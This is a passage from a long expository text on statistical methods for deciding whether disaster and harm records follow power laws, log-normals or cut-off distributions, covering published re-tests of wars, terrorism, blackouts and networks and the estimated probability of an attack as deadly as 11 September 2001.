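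The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to errors at the top of the tail. If fewer than 5 percent of tail events lie above some severity in both the record and the fitted curve, the gap between the two above that severity must be below 0.05. A gap that small is within the range of chance for 100 events, however badly the curve fits the largest disasters. The test is most sensitive to events just above the threshold, where most of the data lie.

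### Why small samples pass

A high p-value means only that the test failed to reject the power law. In much of science, researchers support their claim by rejecting a model, which is harder to do with little data. Here the model they test is the claim itself, so having little data makes the claim less likely to be rejected. Altmann (2024) points out in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that such tests reject virtually no distribution when the sample is small.

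Clauset and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three artificial distributions, all with a threshold of 15: a power law with a tail index of 1.5, a log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and an exponential with a rate of 0.125. With 100 or fewer observations, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so all three passed as power laws. In larger samples, the p-values for the log-normal and the exponential fell towards zero.

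The size of the gaps explains this result. With unlimited data, the best-fitting power law would differ from the exponential by at most 0.07 and from the log-normal by at most 0.04. Chance alone produces a gap above 0.098 in one in ten samples of 100 events drawn from a power law. That limit falls to 0.070 at 200 events and to 0.040 at 600. The test therefore begins to distinguish an exponential from a power law at around 200 tail events, and a log-normal at around 600, provided that the analyst knows the threshold. An analyst who has to estimate the threshold needs an even longer record, because the search tends to discard the events that fit a power law badly.

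Other tests have the same limit. The log severities of a power law are exponential, so their standard deviation equals their mean. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) uses tests based on this property. In simulations with log-normal data, the 100 largest values passed as a power law in 90 percent of runs, and the 500 largest still passed in half. Wrongful rejections of true power laws are a smaller problem. In simulations for *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (2026), a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level rejected between 4.7 and 5.0 percent of true power-law samples of 100 values.

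### How a log-normal imitates a power law

The log-normal needs the larger sample because its curve on logarithmic axes bends so slowly. The logarithm of its density is

ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)

On logarithmic axes, the density exponent is the downward slope of the curve. Differentiating with respect to ln x and changing the sign gives the local density exponent:

α(x) = 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

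This exponent is constant for a power law, but for a log-normal it rises by ln 10/σ², or about 2.3/σ², with every tenfold increase in severity. In the simulated log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the exponent is about 1.6 at a severity of 15, 2.2 at 150 and 2.8 at 1,500.

This drift is hard to see in a small sample because the sample contains few very large events. Of 100 events above 15 from this log-normal, about eight would exceed 150, and the chance that at least one exceeds 1,500 is about 18 percent. A power law fitted to the tail averages over the drift and has a density exponent of about 2.03, or a tail index of 1.03. The fit describes most of the events well, but it gives a 1 in 1,200 chance that a tail event exceeds 15,000, when the true chance is about 1 in 70,000.

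The larger σ is, the wider the range over which a log-normal resembles a power law. PoCS's *Lognormals and friends* (2020), a set of lecture slides from the University of Vermont, shows a log-normal with μ = 0 and σ = 10 that nearly matches a power law over four orders of magnitude. By the formula above, its local exponent rises only from 1 to 1.09 as severity goes from 1 to 10,000. A σ of 10 is extreme, since an increase of one standard deviation in log severity then multiplies severity by about 22,000, compared with 7.4 at σ = 2.

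If σ grows without limit while μ falls far enough to keep the exponent at the threshold fixed, the exponent stops drifting and the tail of the log-normal becomes an exact power law. Corral and González (2018) therefore conclude in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* that, strictly speaking, an analyst can never reject the log-normal in favour of a power law, but can reject only those log-normals that differ noticeably from a power law.

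### The likelihood ratio test

The likelihood ratio test asks which of two models makes the recorded severities more probable. The analyst fits both models to the same tail events and adds up the differences in log-likelihood:

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)]

A positive R favours model 1 and a negative R favours model 2. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, warn that the sign alone is unreliable because R varies by chance from one sample to the next. Vuong's method estimates this variation from the data. R has a standard deviation of about s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences and n is the number of tail events. The analyst calculates z = R/(s√n) and finds the probability p that a standard normal variable lies at least as far from zero as z.

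If p is below 0.1 (|z| > 1.64), the sign of R indicates which model fits better. If p is larger, the comparison is undecided. A small p-value is evidence against the power law in the goodness-of-fit test, but in the likelihood ratio test it means that the sign of R is probably trustworthy. The calculation also assumes that events are independent, but in records of harm they often aren't.

A model can fit the data better than its rival and still fit badly. When the test is inconclusive, the choice of model still matters, because the two models' forecasts beyond the data can differ as much as the chances of 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 70,000 above.

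For the ten severities, the test favours the power law over the exponential, with R = 18.1 and z = 5.2. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, but the margin is wide. The test cannot separate the power law from the log-normal, because the best-fitting log-normal for these events is the limiting case that coincides with the power law, so R is zero. Without the event of severity 300, the log-normal fits better by 0.3 units of log-likelihood, which is far too small a difference to choose between them.

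To measure how often the test errs, Clauset and colleagues generated 1,000 samples of each size from a power law with a = 1.5 and another 1,000 from the log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2. When they classified samples by the sign of R alone, the error rates fell as samples grew but were "uncomfortably large for moderate values" of the sample size. When they counted only wrong classifications with a p-value below 0.05, the error rate fell to a few per thousand, even for quite modest samples. The p-value lowers the error rate by leaving doubtful samples undecided, and adds no information about which model is true.

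Every power law is a limiting case of the log-normal, so an unrestricted log-normal fit can never be worse than a power-law fit to the same tail, and R should never favour the power law. Yet in these simulations R became more positive as samples from a true power law grew, so the fitted log-normals must have stopped short of the limit. A reported result in favour of a power law over a log-normal therefore depends partly on the range of μ and σ that the analyst or software allowed.

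### Power laws with a cut-off

Vuong's method does not work if one model is a special case of the other. A pure power law is a power law with a cut-off whose rate λ is zero, so the version with a cut-off always fits at least as well. If the pure power law is true, both fits converge on it as the sample grows, so R and s shrink towards zero and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution.

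The test for a cut-off compares twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The gain must be at least 1.35 for p to fall below 0.1. At that gain, the data are about four times as probable with the cut-off as without it. The test can either reject the pure power law or give no evidence that a cut-off is needed. A lack of evidence means little when few events lie near the possible cut-off. The same test works for the log-normal when its fit includes the power law as a limiting case.

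Using the two tests together is now standard practice. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), for example, uses them to compare a power law for cyber losses with a log-normal and a power law with a cut-off. Broido and Clauset used the tests to classify networks, with the number of links a node has in place of severity. They count the evidence for a power law as strong only if the tail index is between 1 and 2, the tail has at least 50 observations, the goodness-of-fit p-value is at least 0.1, and the likelihood ratio test favours no rival.

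Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, tested how well this classification works on incomplete data. They simulated networks, kept each link with a fixed probability and classified what remained. The fitted exponents stayed fairly accurate, but the procedure wrongly rejected a large fraction of samples from true power laws. Removing links mainly distorts the small values, so a strict test can reject a sample whose far tail is still close to a power law.

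Sormunen and colleagues also tested an approach from extreme value theory, due to Voitalov and colleagues, which counts any distribution that approaches a power law at large enough values. It estimates ξ, the reciprocal of the tail index, in three ways and classifies the data as a power law if all three estimates exceed 1/4. This approach correctly classified the thinned power laws at every level of thinning, but had limited ability to exclude log-normals and stretched exponentials. That is unsurprising, because the ξ that best fits a log-normal can exceed 1/4 even at very high thresholds, as in the earlier example with σ = 1.4. This lenient approach therefore tends to accept false power laws, whereas the strict method tends to miss true ones when the data are incomplete.

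### Very large samples and finite systems

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million events, the limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is about 0.001, so a power law fails the test if its cumulative probability is off by 0.2 percentage points at any event size. Altmann argues that statistical laws are meant to capture one main feature of a system, while a test on a large sample rejects them for any small deviation, whether or not it matters in practice. He recommends comparing simple models with one another instead of asking whether one of them is exactly true.

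Comparing a power law with its rivals can still mislead, because the way the data are rounded can change which model fits better. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* compares a log-normal with a truncated power law on about two million movements. At the original resolution, the log-normal is ahead by 8,174 units of log-likelihood. With distances rounded to 1 km, the truncated power law is ahead by 159, and with rounding to 2 km the log-normal leads again, by 38,036. All three margins look overwhelming, since gains of 1 or 2 units are often enough for a significant result, yet the choice of rounding has nothing to do with how people move.

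A finite system can also hide a true power law. In a network of 1,000 nodes, no node can link to more than 999 others, so the tail has to bend downwards near that limit even if the underlying process would otherwise produce a power law. The bend can look like a log-normal or a cut-off. In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, Serafino and colleagues (2019) used finite-size scaling, a technique from statistical physics, to try to tell whether the bend comes from the size of the system or from the process that generates the data. If the bend moves outwards in a regular way as the system gets larger, it comes from the system's size.

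They found this pattern in many real networks and concluded that finite size often hides an underlying power law. Broido and Clauset had concluded from similar data that networks with power laws are rare. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because one side tests for a power law in the observed range and the other for one that would appear in an ever larger system. For forecasts of harm in a world of fixed size, the bend matters whatever its cause. Finite-size scaling is hard to apply to wars or pandemics because there are no worlds of different sizes to compare.

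### Whether mechanism can decide

When the tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking whether a known mechanism favours one distribution. This seldom settles the matter, because nearly the same process can generate a power law or a lognormal, as Mitzenmacher (2001) shows in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*.

Suppose that a quantity changes by a random percentage at each step, so that X_j = F_j × X_(j−1), where the factors F_j are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

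ln X_j = ln X_0 + ln F_1 + … + ln F_j

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms with finite variance is approximately normal, so X_j is approximately log-normal. Biologists have used this model for the growth of organisms and economists for share prices.

Adding a floor changes the result to a power law. In an example based on Champernowne's 1953 model of incomes, a person's income halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3 at each step, but can never fall below a minimum m. In equilibrium, as many people move up from any income class as move down into it from the class above. Moving down is twice as likely as moving up, so each class must hold half as many people as the one below it. Half of all people then have incomes of at least 2m and a quarter have at least 4m, so P(X ≥ x) = m/x, a power law with a tail index of 1. Without the floor, the same halving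 and doubling produces a log-normal distribution that keeps spreading out indefinitely.

If the chance of doubling is q, the index is log₂((1 − q)/q), which is about 1.2 for q = 0.3 and 0.6 for q = 0.4. Even an analyst who is sure of the mechanism would therefore have to know q precisely to forecast extremes. A reporting threshold does not act as a floor of this kind. It leaves small events out of the record but does not change how the large ones grew, so a log-normal tail remains log-normal.

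Exchange between the growing quantities has a similar effect to a floor. In *Role of volatility mixing in wealth condensation transition*, Hur, Ha and Jeong (2026) study a model in which each person's wealth fluctuates by random percentages of size β while wealth flows between people at rate J. Without exchange, each person's wealth would follow the log-normal process. If everyone exchanges with everyone else, the tail index is 1 + 2J/β². If people exchange with only a few neighbours, the index also depends on who is connected to whom. In their simulations, linking people with stable wealth to people with volatile wealth made the overall tail heavier.

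A random stopping time also turns a log-normal into a power law. Suppose that the logarithm of a quantity starts at 0 and wanders with a variance equal to the elapsed time t. If every observation comes at the same time, the quantity is log-normal. If instead each process stops at a constant rate r, the observations are a blend of log-normals with different variances, and the density above 1 is

p(x) = √(r/2) × x^(−1 − √(2r))

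If the process stops at a constant rate r, the final sizes follow a power law with tail index √(2r). The average process lasts 1/r, so an average duration of 2 gives an index of 1, and an average duration of 1/2 gives an index of 2. Data breaches that grow by random percentages would follow a power law if the chance of discovery were the same every day. If an annual audit ended every breach at the same age, the sizes would be log-normal.

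Mitzenmacher suggests that power laws may be the more robust model, since either a floor or a random stopping time is enough to produce one. But he doubts that a definitive answer is possible, because situations that look alike may differ in small details like these. Since at least the 1950s, economists have debated whether a log-normal or a power law better describes incomes. Aitchison and Brown found in that decade that a log-normal fitted lower incomes better and a power law fitted higher ones better.

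Inferring the mechanism from the distribution is no safer. Preferential attachment, in which new web links go mostly to pages that already have many, also produces a power law, with a tail index of 2 if half the links go to pages chosen at random. Researchers can use a mechanism to choose between the two distributions only if evidence other than the severities themselves shows how events grow, whether anything stops them from shrinking, and what ends them.

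## What happened when published power-law claims were tested

In a paper published in 2009, Clauset and colleagues applied their two tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. These included word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, the populations of US cities, wars, terrorist attacks and earthquakes. The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test in seven cases and passed it in 17. Passing seldom established that the data followed a power law, because a log-normal usually fitted the same data about equally well.

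### Twenty-four data sets

The seven data sets that failed the test covered forest fires, earthquakes, the fortunes of the richest Americans, the metabolic network of a bacterium, and three measures of web traffic (download sizes, hits on web sites and links to them). The test wrongly rejects about one true power law in ten, so chance could easily explain two or three failures in 24, but seven are hard to attribute to chance. Six of the seven p-values round to zero, and only the forest fires, at p = 0.05, came close to passing.

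Large samples failed the test more often than small ones. Four of the eight data sets with at least 1,000 tail events failed, compared with three of the other 16. Of those 16, six had fewer than 200 tail events, and none of the six failed. Small samples rarely fail whatever their distribution, so this pattern would appear even if few of the 24 data sets truly followed a power law.

Clauset and colleagues then compared each power law with its rivals and rated the support for it.

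| Rating | Data sets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | The power law fits well and no rival is plausible |
| Moderate | 10 | The power law fits well, but so does at least one rival |
| With cut-off | 10 | A power law with a cut-off fits clearly better than a pure one |
| None | 3 | The data probably do not follow a power law |

"With cut-off" means that a power law with a cut-off fits better than a pure power law. In some of these cases, a log-normal or a stretched exponential also fits well. Of the ten data sets with this label, six had passed the goodness-of-fit test as pure power laws and four had failed. Solar flares passed with a p-value of 1.00, yet adding a cut-off makes the same data about 90 times as probable. The few largest flares, where a cut-off shows, barely affect the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance used in the test.

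The three data sets rated "none" are the web downloads, the fortunes and the metabolic network. The power law failed in all three, but no alternative fitted significantly better, so none of the candidate distributions described the data well.

The only data set rated "good" was word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. Clauset and colleagues write that none of the alternatives "carries any weight" there, but in their own table the comparison with a log-normal has p = 0.69, which is undecided by their own rule. The results for citation counts of scientific papers are almost the same. Both data sets pass the goodness-of-fit test, favour the power law over the exponential and the stretched exponential, and need no cut-off. The log-normal comparison slightly favours the power law for words and the log-normal for citations (p = 0.89). Citations were rated "moderate" rather than "good" apparently because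 of the sign of this difference, which chance could easily have reversed.

Even the tendency to favour the power law is suspect, because a complete log-normal fit can never be worse than a power-law fit. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), a study of the amounts held in individual Bitcoin outputs, notes that the same is true of a stretched exponential fit. The 2009 results in favour of the power law are therefore evidence only against log-normals and stretched exponentials that curve visibly.

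In 18 of the 24 data sets, the test could not distinguish the power law from the log-normal. The log-normal fit significantly better in five, and the power law did so only for web downloads, where it had already failed the goodness-of-fit test.

The re-test also changed some published exponents. Earlier analyses of the citation data had given tail indices of 1.5 and 1.9, which both imply infinite variance. Clauset and colleagues found 2.16 ± 0.06, which implies a finite variance.

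### Wars, attacks, blackouts, fires and earthquakes

Five of the data sets record harmful events or the hazards behind them. The table converts their exponents to the tail index a.

| Record | Tail events | Tail index a | Goodness-of-fit p | Against a log-normal | Against a cut-off | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 | 70 of 115 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | Undecided (p = 0.46) | Undecided (p = 0.19) | Moderate |
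| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 547 of 9,101 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | Undecided (p = 0.78) | Undecided (p = 0.70) | Moderate |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 59 of 211 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | Undecided (p = 0.68) | Undecided (p = 0.38) | Moderate |
| US forest fires, 1986–1996 | 521 of 203,785 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | Log-normal better (p = 0.08) | Cut-off better (p < 0.01) | With cut-off |
| Californian earthquakes, 1910–1992 | 11,697 of 19,302 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | Log-normal better (p < 0.01) | Cut-off better (p < 0.01) | With cut-off |

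The earthquake catalogue has by far the most tail events and the clearest result, which is evidence against a pure power law. Its index of 0.64 would imply an infinite mean, but the mean is finite with an exponential cut-off, so the index alone is misleading. For wars, attacks and blackouts, every comparison with a log-normal or a power law with a cut-off is inconclusive. The tests don't justify rejecting the power law for these three or preferring it to a log-normal.

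Blackouts are the most uncertain of the five, because the test could not rule out even an exponential (p = 0.23). The two models give very different forecasts. Under the fitted power law, about 1 in 230 blackouts in the tail would cut off at least 15 million customers, twice the largest on record. The published average for all 211 blackouts is 254,000 customers, so the 59 in the tail average at most 908,000. Under an exponential with that average, the chance that a tail blackout would reach 15 million is less than 1 in 2 billion.

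The same arithmetic suggests that the likelihood ratio test was too weak here. Under that exponential, the chance that any of 59 tail blackouts would reach the actual record of 7.5 million customers is at most about 1 in 770. The record blackout is strong evidence against the exponential, but a single extreme event also increases the test's estimate of chance variation, so the result is not statistically significant. A test can therefore be inconclusive even when the alternative distribution fits the largest event poorly.

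### A rejected log-normal returns

The terrorism result reversed an earlier one. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007; preprint 2006), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied attacks worldwide since 1968. They set the threshold at 12 deaths, which left 547 attacks in the tail, and estimated a tail index of 1.38 ± 0.06. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value above 0.9, and they reported that they could "convincingly reject" a log-normal, with p below 0.05.

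The 2009 paper, which Aaron Clauset also co-wrote, used the same 9,101 deadly attacks, threshold and 547 tail events. This time the log-normal fitted very slightly better than the power law, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.78).

Both papers used the same data, but the earlier one applied a goodness-of-fit test to the log-normal by itself, while the later one fitted both models to the tail and compared their likelihoods. That difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because some log-normals are almost identical to the fitted power law above 12 deaths. If the power law passes easily on those 547 attacks, the best log-normal must pass too. The rejected log-normal was probably fitted to a wider set of attacks, or had parameters that could not come close to the power-law limit. A log-normal fitted to all 9,101 attacks, for example, could fail because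 it did not match the thousands that killed only a few people, and that failure would not be evidence against a log-normal tail.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch are more cautious in the appendix to the earlier paper than in its main text. They concede there that heavy-tailed distributions can be statistically indistinguishable when the data span only a few orders of magnitude. They nevertheless propose "Richardson's Law", the conjecture that the severities of all deadly human conflicts follow power laws. It is named after Lewis Fry Richardson, who in the 1940s had found the pattern in wars.

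The standard error on the index also grew, from 0.06 to 0.2. The smaller figure matches the textbook formula for 547 events with a known threshold. When Clauset and colleagues let the threshold vary in the bootstrap, the number of tail events became 547 ± 1,663. Across one standard error either way, the chance that a tail attack is more than 1,000 times the threshold varies by a factor of about 2 with an index of 1.38 ± 0.06, but by a factor of about 16 with 1.4 ± 0.2.

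Clauset, Young and Gleditsch also proposed a mechanism for the power law. In their model, an attack's potential severity grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance of carrying it out falls exponentially because the authorities may intervene. This is a form of growth with a random stopping time, and it produces a power law. They call it a toy model and acknowledge several unrealistic idealizations, so it can't be used to choose between the two distributions.

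### Rejected, beaten and unproven

In 2012 the mathematicians Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that most reported power laws lack statistical support and a convincing mechanism. They wrote that the great majority of the claims examined had failed statistical testing, citing the 2009 re-test. Johnston's Physics World news item, *Pondering the power law*, quotes their opinion that even the statistically successful cases offer "little more than anecdotal value".

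The 2009 tables do not support that stronger wording. A power law can fail because it fits badly, because another distribution fits better, or because the data cannot distinguish it from another distribution. The following counts group the 24 data sets by these outcomes.

| Outcome for the pure power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Rejected, with no rival significantly better | 3 |
| Rejected, with a rival significantly better | 4 |
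| Not rejected, but a rival fits better | 6 |
| Not rejected and not beaten, but not separated from a log-normal | 11 |

Seven power laws were rejected, and 13 were either rejected or fitted less well than an alternative. That is a slim majority, and it includes US surnames only because the p-value for a cut-off is exactly 0.10. The milder criticism, that most claims lack statistical support, holds if support means evidence for a power law over a log-normal. No data set had a power law that both fitted well and was favored over a log-normal.

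Wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts are all among the 11 unproven cases. The lack of evidence for a power law in these cases does not mean that their tails are probably thin.

The claim that yearly changes in public spending follow a power law is also unproven. Political scientists had made it mainly because the distribution looked straight on logarithmic axes. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested 204 changes for total, domestic and defence spending, with 60, 69 and 48 observations in the tails. The power law was not rejected in any of the three (p-values from 0.25 to 0.62), but no comparison with an exponential, a log-normal or a stretched exponential significantly favoured either distribution. The largest change in each tail was less than three times the threshold, and almost any falling curve looks straight over so short a range.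 Fatke also placed the real histogram among simulated ones from several distributions and found it hard to tell apart from them.

Stumpf and Porter argued that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it. This is reasonable for events about as large as those already on record, because the competing fits agree in that range. The fits diverge for larger events, so it is poor advice for anyone forecasting unprecedented disasters.

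### The dispute over scale-free networks

The largest re-test concerned networks. A network is usually called scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law, and for two decades many researchers believed nearly all networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life in *Scale-free networks are rare* (*Nature Communications*, 2019). About 4 percent met their strictest standard. A power law was at least a plausible fit in 29 percent, and 49 percent showed no direct or indirect evidence of one.

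Their best-known figure is that a log-normal fits as well as or better than a power law in 88 percent of the data sets. The log-normal fit better in 48 percent, and the test was inconclusive in another 40 percent. The power law fit better in the remaining 12 percent. If the inconclusive cases are counted in its favor instead, the power law fits as well as or better than the log-normal in 52 percent.

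The mix of networks also affects the overall percentages. Networks of fungi and slime moulds make up 28 percent of the collection, and none showed any evidence of a power law. Without them, the share of networks that a power law plausibly fits rises from 29 to 40 percent, and the share meeting the strictest standard rises from 4 to 5 percent.

Broido and Clauset's categories do not carry over well to data on harm. A data set can qualify as "strong" even if the comparison between the power law and a rival distribution is undecided, so the terrorism and blackout records would qualify, although they were rated only "moderate" in 2009. The war record would not qualify, because its index of 0.7 is below the range from 1 to 2 that is especially important in network theory.

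Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, answered the preprint of the study with a different definition. They argue that real processes are too noisy to produce an exact power law above any threshold, and that even the standard model of preferential attachment does not produce one. They count a distribution as a power law if

P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) × x^(−a)

where ℓ is a slowly varying function, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t > 0. The function ℓ can be a constant, which gives the pure power law, or a logarithm, or something that behaves erratically over any finite range before it settles down. Of 35 undirected networks, where links have no direction, 49 percent qualified under their rule, the lenient one that Sormunen and colleagues later examined. Their collection was different from Broido and Clauset's, so the percentages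 are not directly comparable.

Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite sample can test whether data meet the looser definition. In the first of their two artificial examples, 9,998 observations in 10,000 are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest follow a power law with a = 1. A record much shorter than 5,000 observations seems to have a hard maximum at 2, although the true mean is infinite. In the second, a power law with the same index has an exponential cut-off at 500 times the threshold, but it looks like a true power law in a record of fewer than about 500 observations.

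In the second example, the cut-off lowers the predicted probability that an event exceeds 10,000 times the threshold from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 trillion. A forecaster with only a short record could not tell whether the cut-off exists.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, proposes separate names for two definitions, one for finite networks and one for the limit of endless growth. The choice between them is still open in practice. D'Antonio, Mai and Vandierendonck (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe both in a study of network link weights and adopt the strict one.

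Voitalov and colleagues' definition is less useful than the strict one for forecasting disasters, because it restricts the tail only in the limit as severity grows without bound. It allows ℓ to take any shape up to a billion deaths, so a tail can qualify as a power law and still give almost any probability to a war that kills 100 million people. The strict definition at least assigns a probability to every severity above the threshold, and an analyst can check those probabilities against the recorded events. A forecaster only needs to know whether the same index holds from the largest recorded event up to the disaster in question.

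### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

The estimated exponent also depends on how wide a range of severities the record covers. In *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, Aschwanden and Scholkmann (2025) gathered 64 published and new fits, including those of Newman and of Clauset and colleagues. They were testing a theory that systems such as sandpiles drift into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. When the fit covered less than three decades (a factor of 1,000 between the smallest and largest event), tail indices ranged from about 0.5 to 3.3. When it covered more, they clustered around 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

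Aschwanden and Scholkmann infer from that spread a typical error of 15 percent in the density exponent, compared with the 1 percent that many papers report. The corresponding error in the tail index is about 30 percent. Raising the tail index from 0.7 to 1.3 lowers the probability of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of about 60.

Harm records fall short of that threshold. The blackout fits cover 1.5 to 1.7 decades and the terrorism fits 2.0 to 2.4, and in both cases the estimated exponent differed significantly between two methods that Aschwanden applied to the same phenomena in 2019 and 2021. Stumpf and Porter suggested a weaker rule of thumb, a straight line over two decades on both axes. A record needs at least 100 tail events to cover two decades of exceedance probability, so the wars (70 events) and the blackouts (59) fail that rule as well.

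The 15 percent figure depends on the different phenomena sharing one true exponent, as the theory predicts. If earthquakes and word frequencies have different exponents, some of the spread is real variation. The three-decade rule also selects for heavy tails. The largest of n events lies near n^(1/a) times the threshold, so covering three decades takes about 1,000 tail events when a = 1, about 16,000 when a = 1.4, and about 8 billion when a = 3.3. Data with a high index almost never pass the rule, which by itself would make the surviving estimates cluster at low values. The warning about narrow ranges still holds, but the agreement among wide-range fits is weaker evidence for a universal exponent than it appears.

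Recent work in finance and economics has mostly found evidence against the pure power law or left the question open. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, ran 11 goodness-of-fit tests on Bitcoin balances and daily returns. The power law failed eight of them, and the log-normal fit decisively better wherever the test had enough statistical power. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* bases its conclusion on eight snapshots of the currency. It also extrapolates the fitted power law and counts how many outputs it predicts above the largest in existence, and above the total supply of coins. A power law for war deaths could be checked in a similar way against the size of the world's population.

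*Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reports tests of a power law at two levels of detail, and the power law fails a different test at each. For losses by country, the goodness-of-fit test rejects the power law, but the comparison with a log-normal is inconclusive (p = 0.19). For losses by country and industry, the power law passes the goodness-of-fit test, but the log-normal fits better (p = 0.08). Because losses cannot exceed 100 percent and all the fitted distributions are unbounded, the paper treats the fits as descriptions of the observed range, not as models of the tail.

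*Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) studies waves of stress in government debt. The log-normal fits its data better than the power law, but with p = 0.107 the comparison is inconclusive at a cut-off of 0.1. Slightly different data could have put p below the cut-off and counted against the power law. The paper claims only that the tail is heavy.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) analyses cascades of activity among AI agents built on language models and reports that a power law fits marginally better than a log-normal (p = 0.030). The log-likelihoods differ by only 0.22, so the two fitted curves must be nearly identical, and Vuong's p-value is unreliable when they are. Comparing the power law with a version that has a cut-off gave p = 0.997, so the data show no sign of a cut-off.

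Comparing models on data not used to fit them is fairer, because it removes the automatic advantage of the model with more parameters. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) does this for bursts of typing and revision in essays. For revisions of at least 100 characters, with 1,598 test episodes, the power law scored about the same as the log-normal and the power law with a cut-off. For bursts of new text of at least 400 characters, both alternatives scored better than the power law, although the test set had only 36 episodes. The result therefore varied with the type of event and the threshold, even within one set of essays.

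Researchers studying armed conflict still often fit a power law without testing alternative distributions. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) deliberately fits only a power law, because a model in which groups of fighters merge and split predicts one. It proposes treating a falling exponent as a sign that large attacks are becoming more likely. If casualties were log-normally distributed, the fitted exponent would also fall whenever the fitting procedure picked a lower threshold, causing a false alarm. The paper leaves tests of this sensitivity to future work.

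For wars between states, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) shows a power law with a tail index of 0.53 ± 0.07 above 7,061 battle deaths. Under that fit, about one in 60 wars above the threshold would kill at least as many soldiers as the Second World War (16.6 million). The threshold is just below the median of the 95 wars on record, so roughly 50 wars are in the tail. With that many wars, the textbook formula a/√n gives an error of about 0.07. The published margin is the same size, so it seems to leave out uncertainty about the threshold, as the first estimate for terrorism did.

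## Estimating the chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been, given all the other attacks on record. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch explain that the database counts the 11 September attacks as three events, one for each location. The one in New York killed 2,749 people, while the next deadliest event, a set of truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in August 2007, killed about 500. Estimating the probability therefore requires extending a fitted curve to more than five times the death toll of the largest other attack.

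### Resample, refit, average

Clauset and Woodard first removed the New York attack, so that it could not influence the curve they would judge it by. They then followed four steps:

1. Draw a new record from the remaining attacks by bootstrap.
2. Fit a tail model to the new record and count the n events above the threshold.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one of n + 1 tail events kills 2,749 people or more. The extra event takes the place of the one they removed.
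4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and average the results.

If F(x) is the chance that a tail event is smaller than x, the third step gives 1 − F(x)^(n + 1). The spread of the 10,000 results gives a 90 percent interval.

About 994 attacks killed at least ten people, and a single power-law fit to them gives a tail index of 1.4. Under that fit, one in 2,600 such attacks kills at least 2,749 people, so the chance of at least one among the 994 is 32 percent. The chance would be 49 percent with an index of 1.3 and 20 percent with an index of 1.5.

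In an earlier report, from 2009, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, estimated the chance at 23 percent. It used a power law for all deadly attacks, including those with one death. Clauset and Woodard repeated that calculation with corrected inputs and got 18 percent. But a power law that starts at one death implies that 4.0 percent of attacks kill ten or more people, when the real share is 7.5 percent. It therefore underpredicts larger attacks too.

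### Between 11 and 35 percent

Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential to the tail because earlier tests on terrorism data had failed to distinguish the power law from the other two.

| Tail model | Chance per deadly attack | Chance over 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
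| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold 10 | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

They had decided to call the attack statistically unlikely if its estimated chance was below 1 percent. All four estimates are far above that, so they concluded that its size was not an outlier. None of the estimates is precise, however. The intervals for the log-normal and for the power law with the same threshold do not overlap, so at least one must miss the true value. Each interval measures the uncertainty within one model and leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right.

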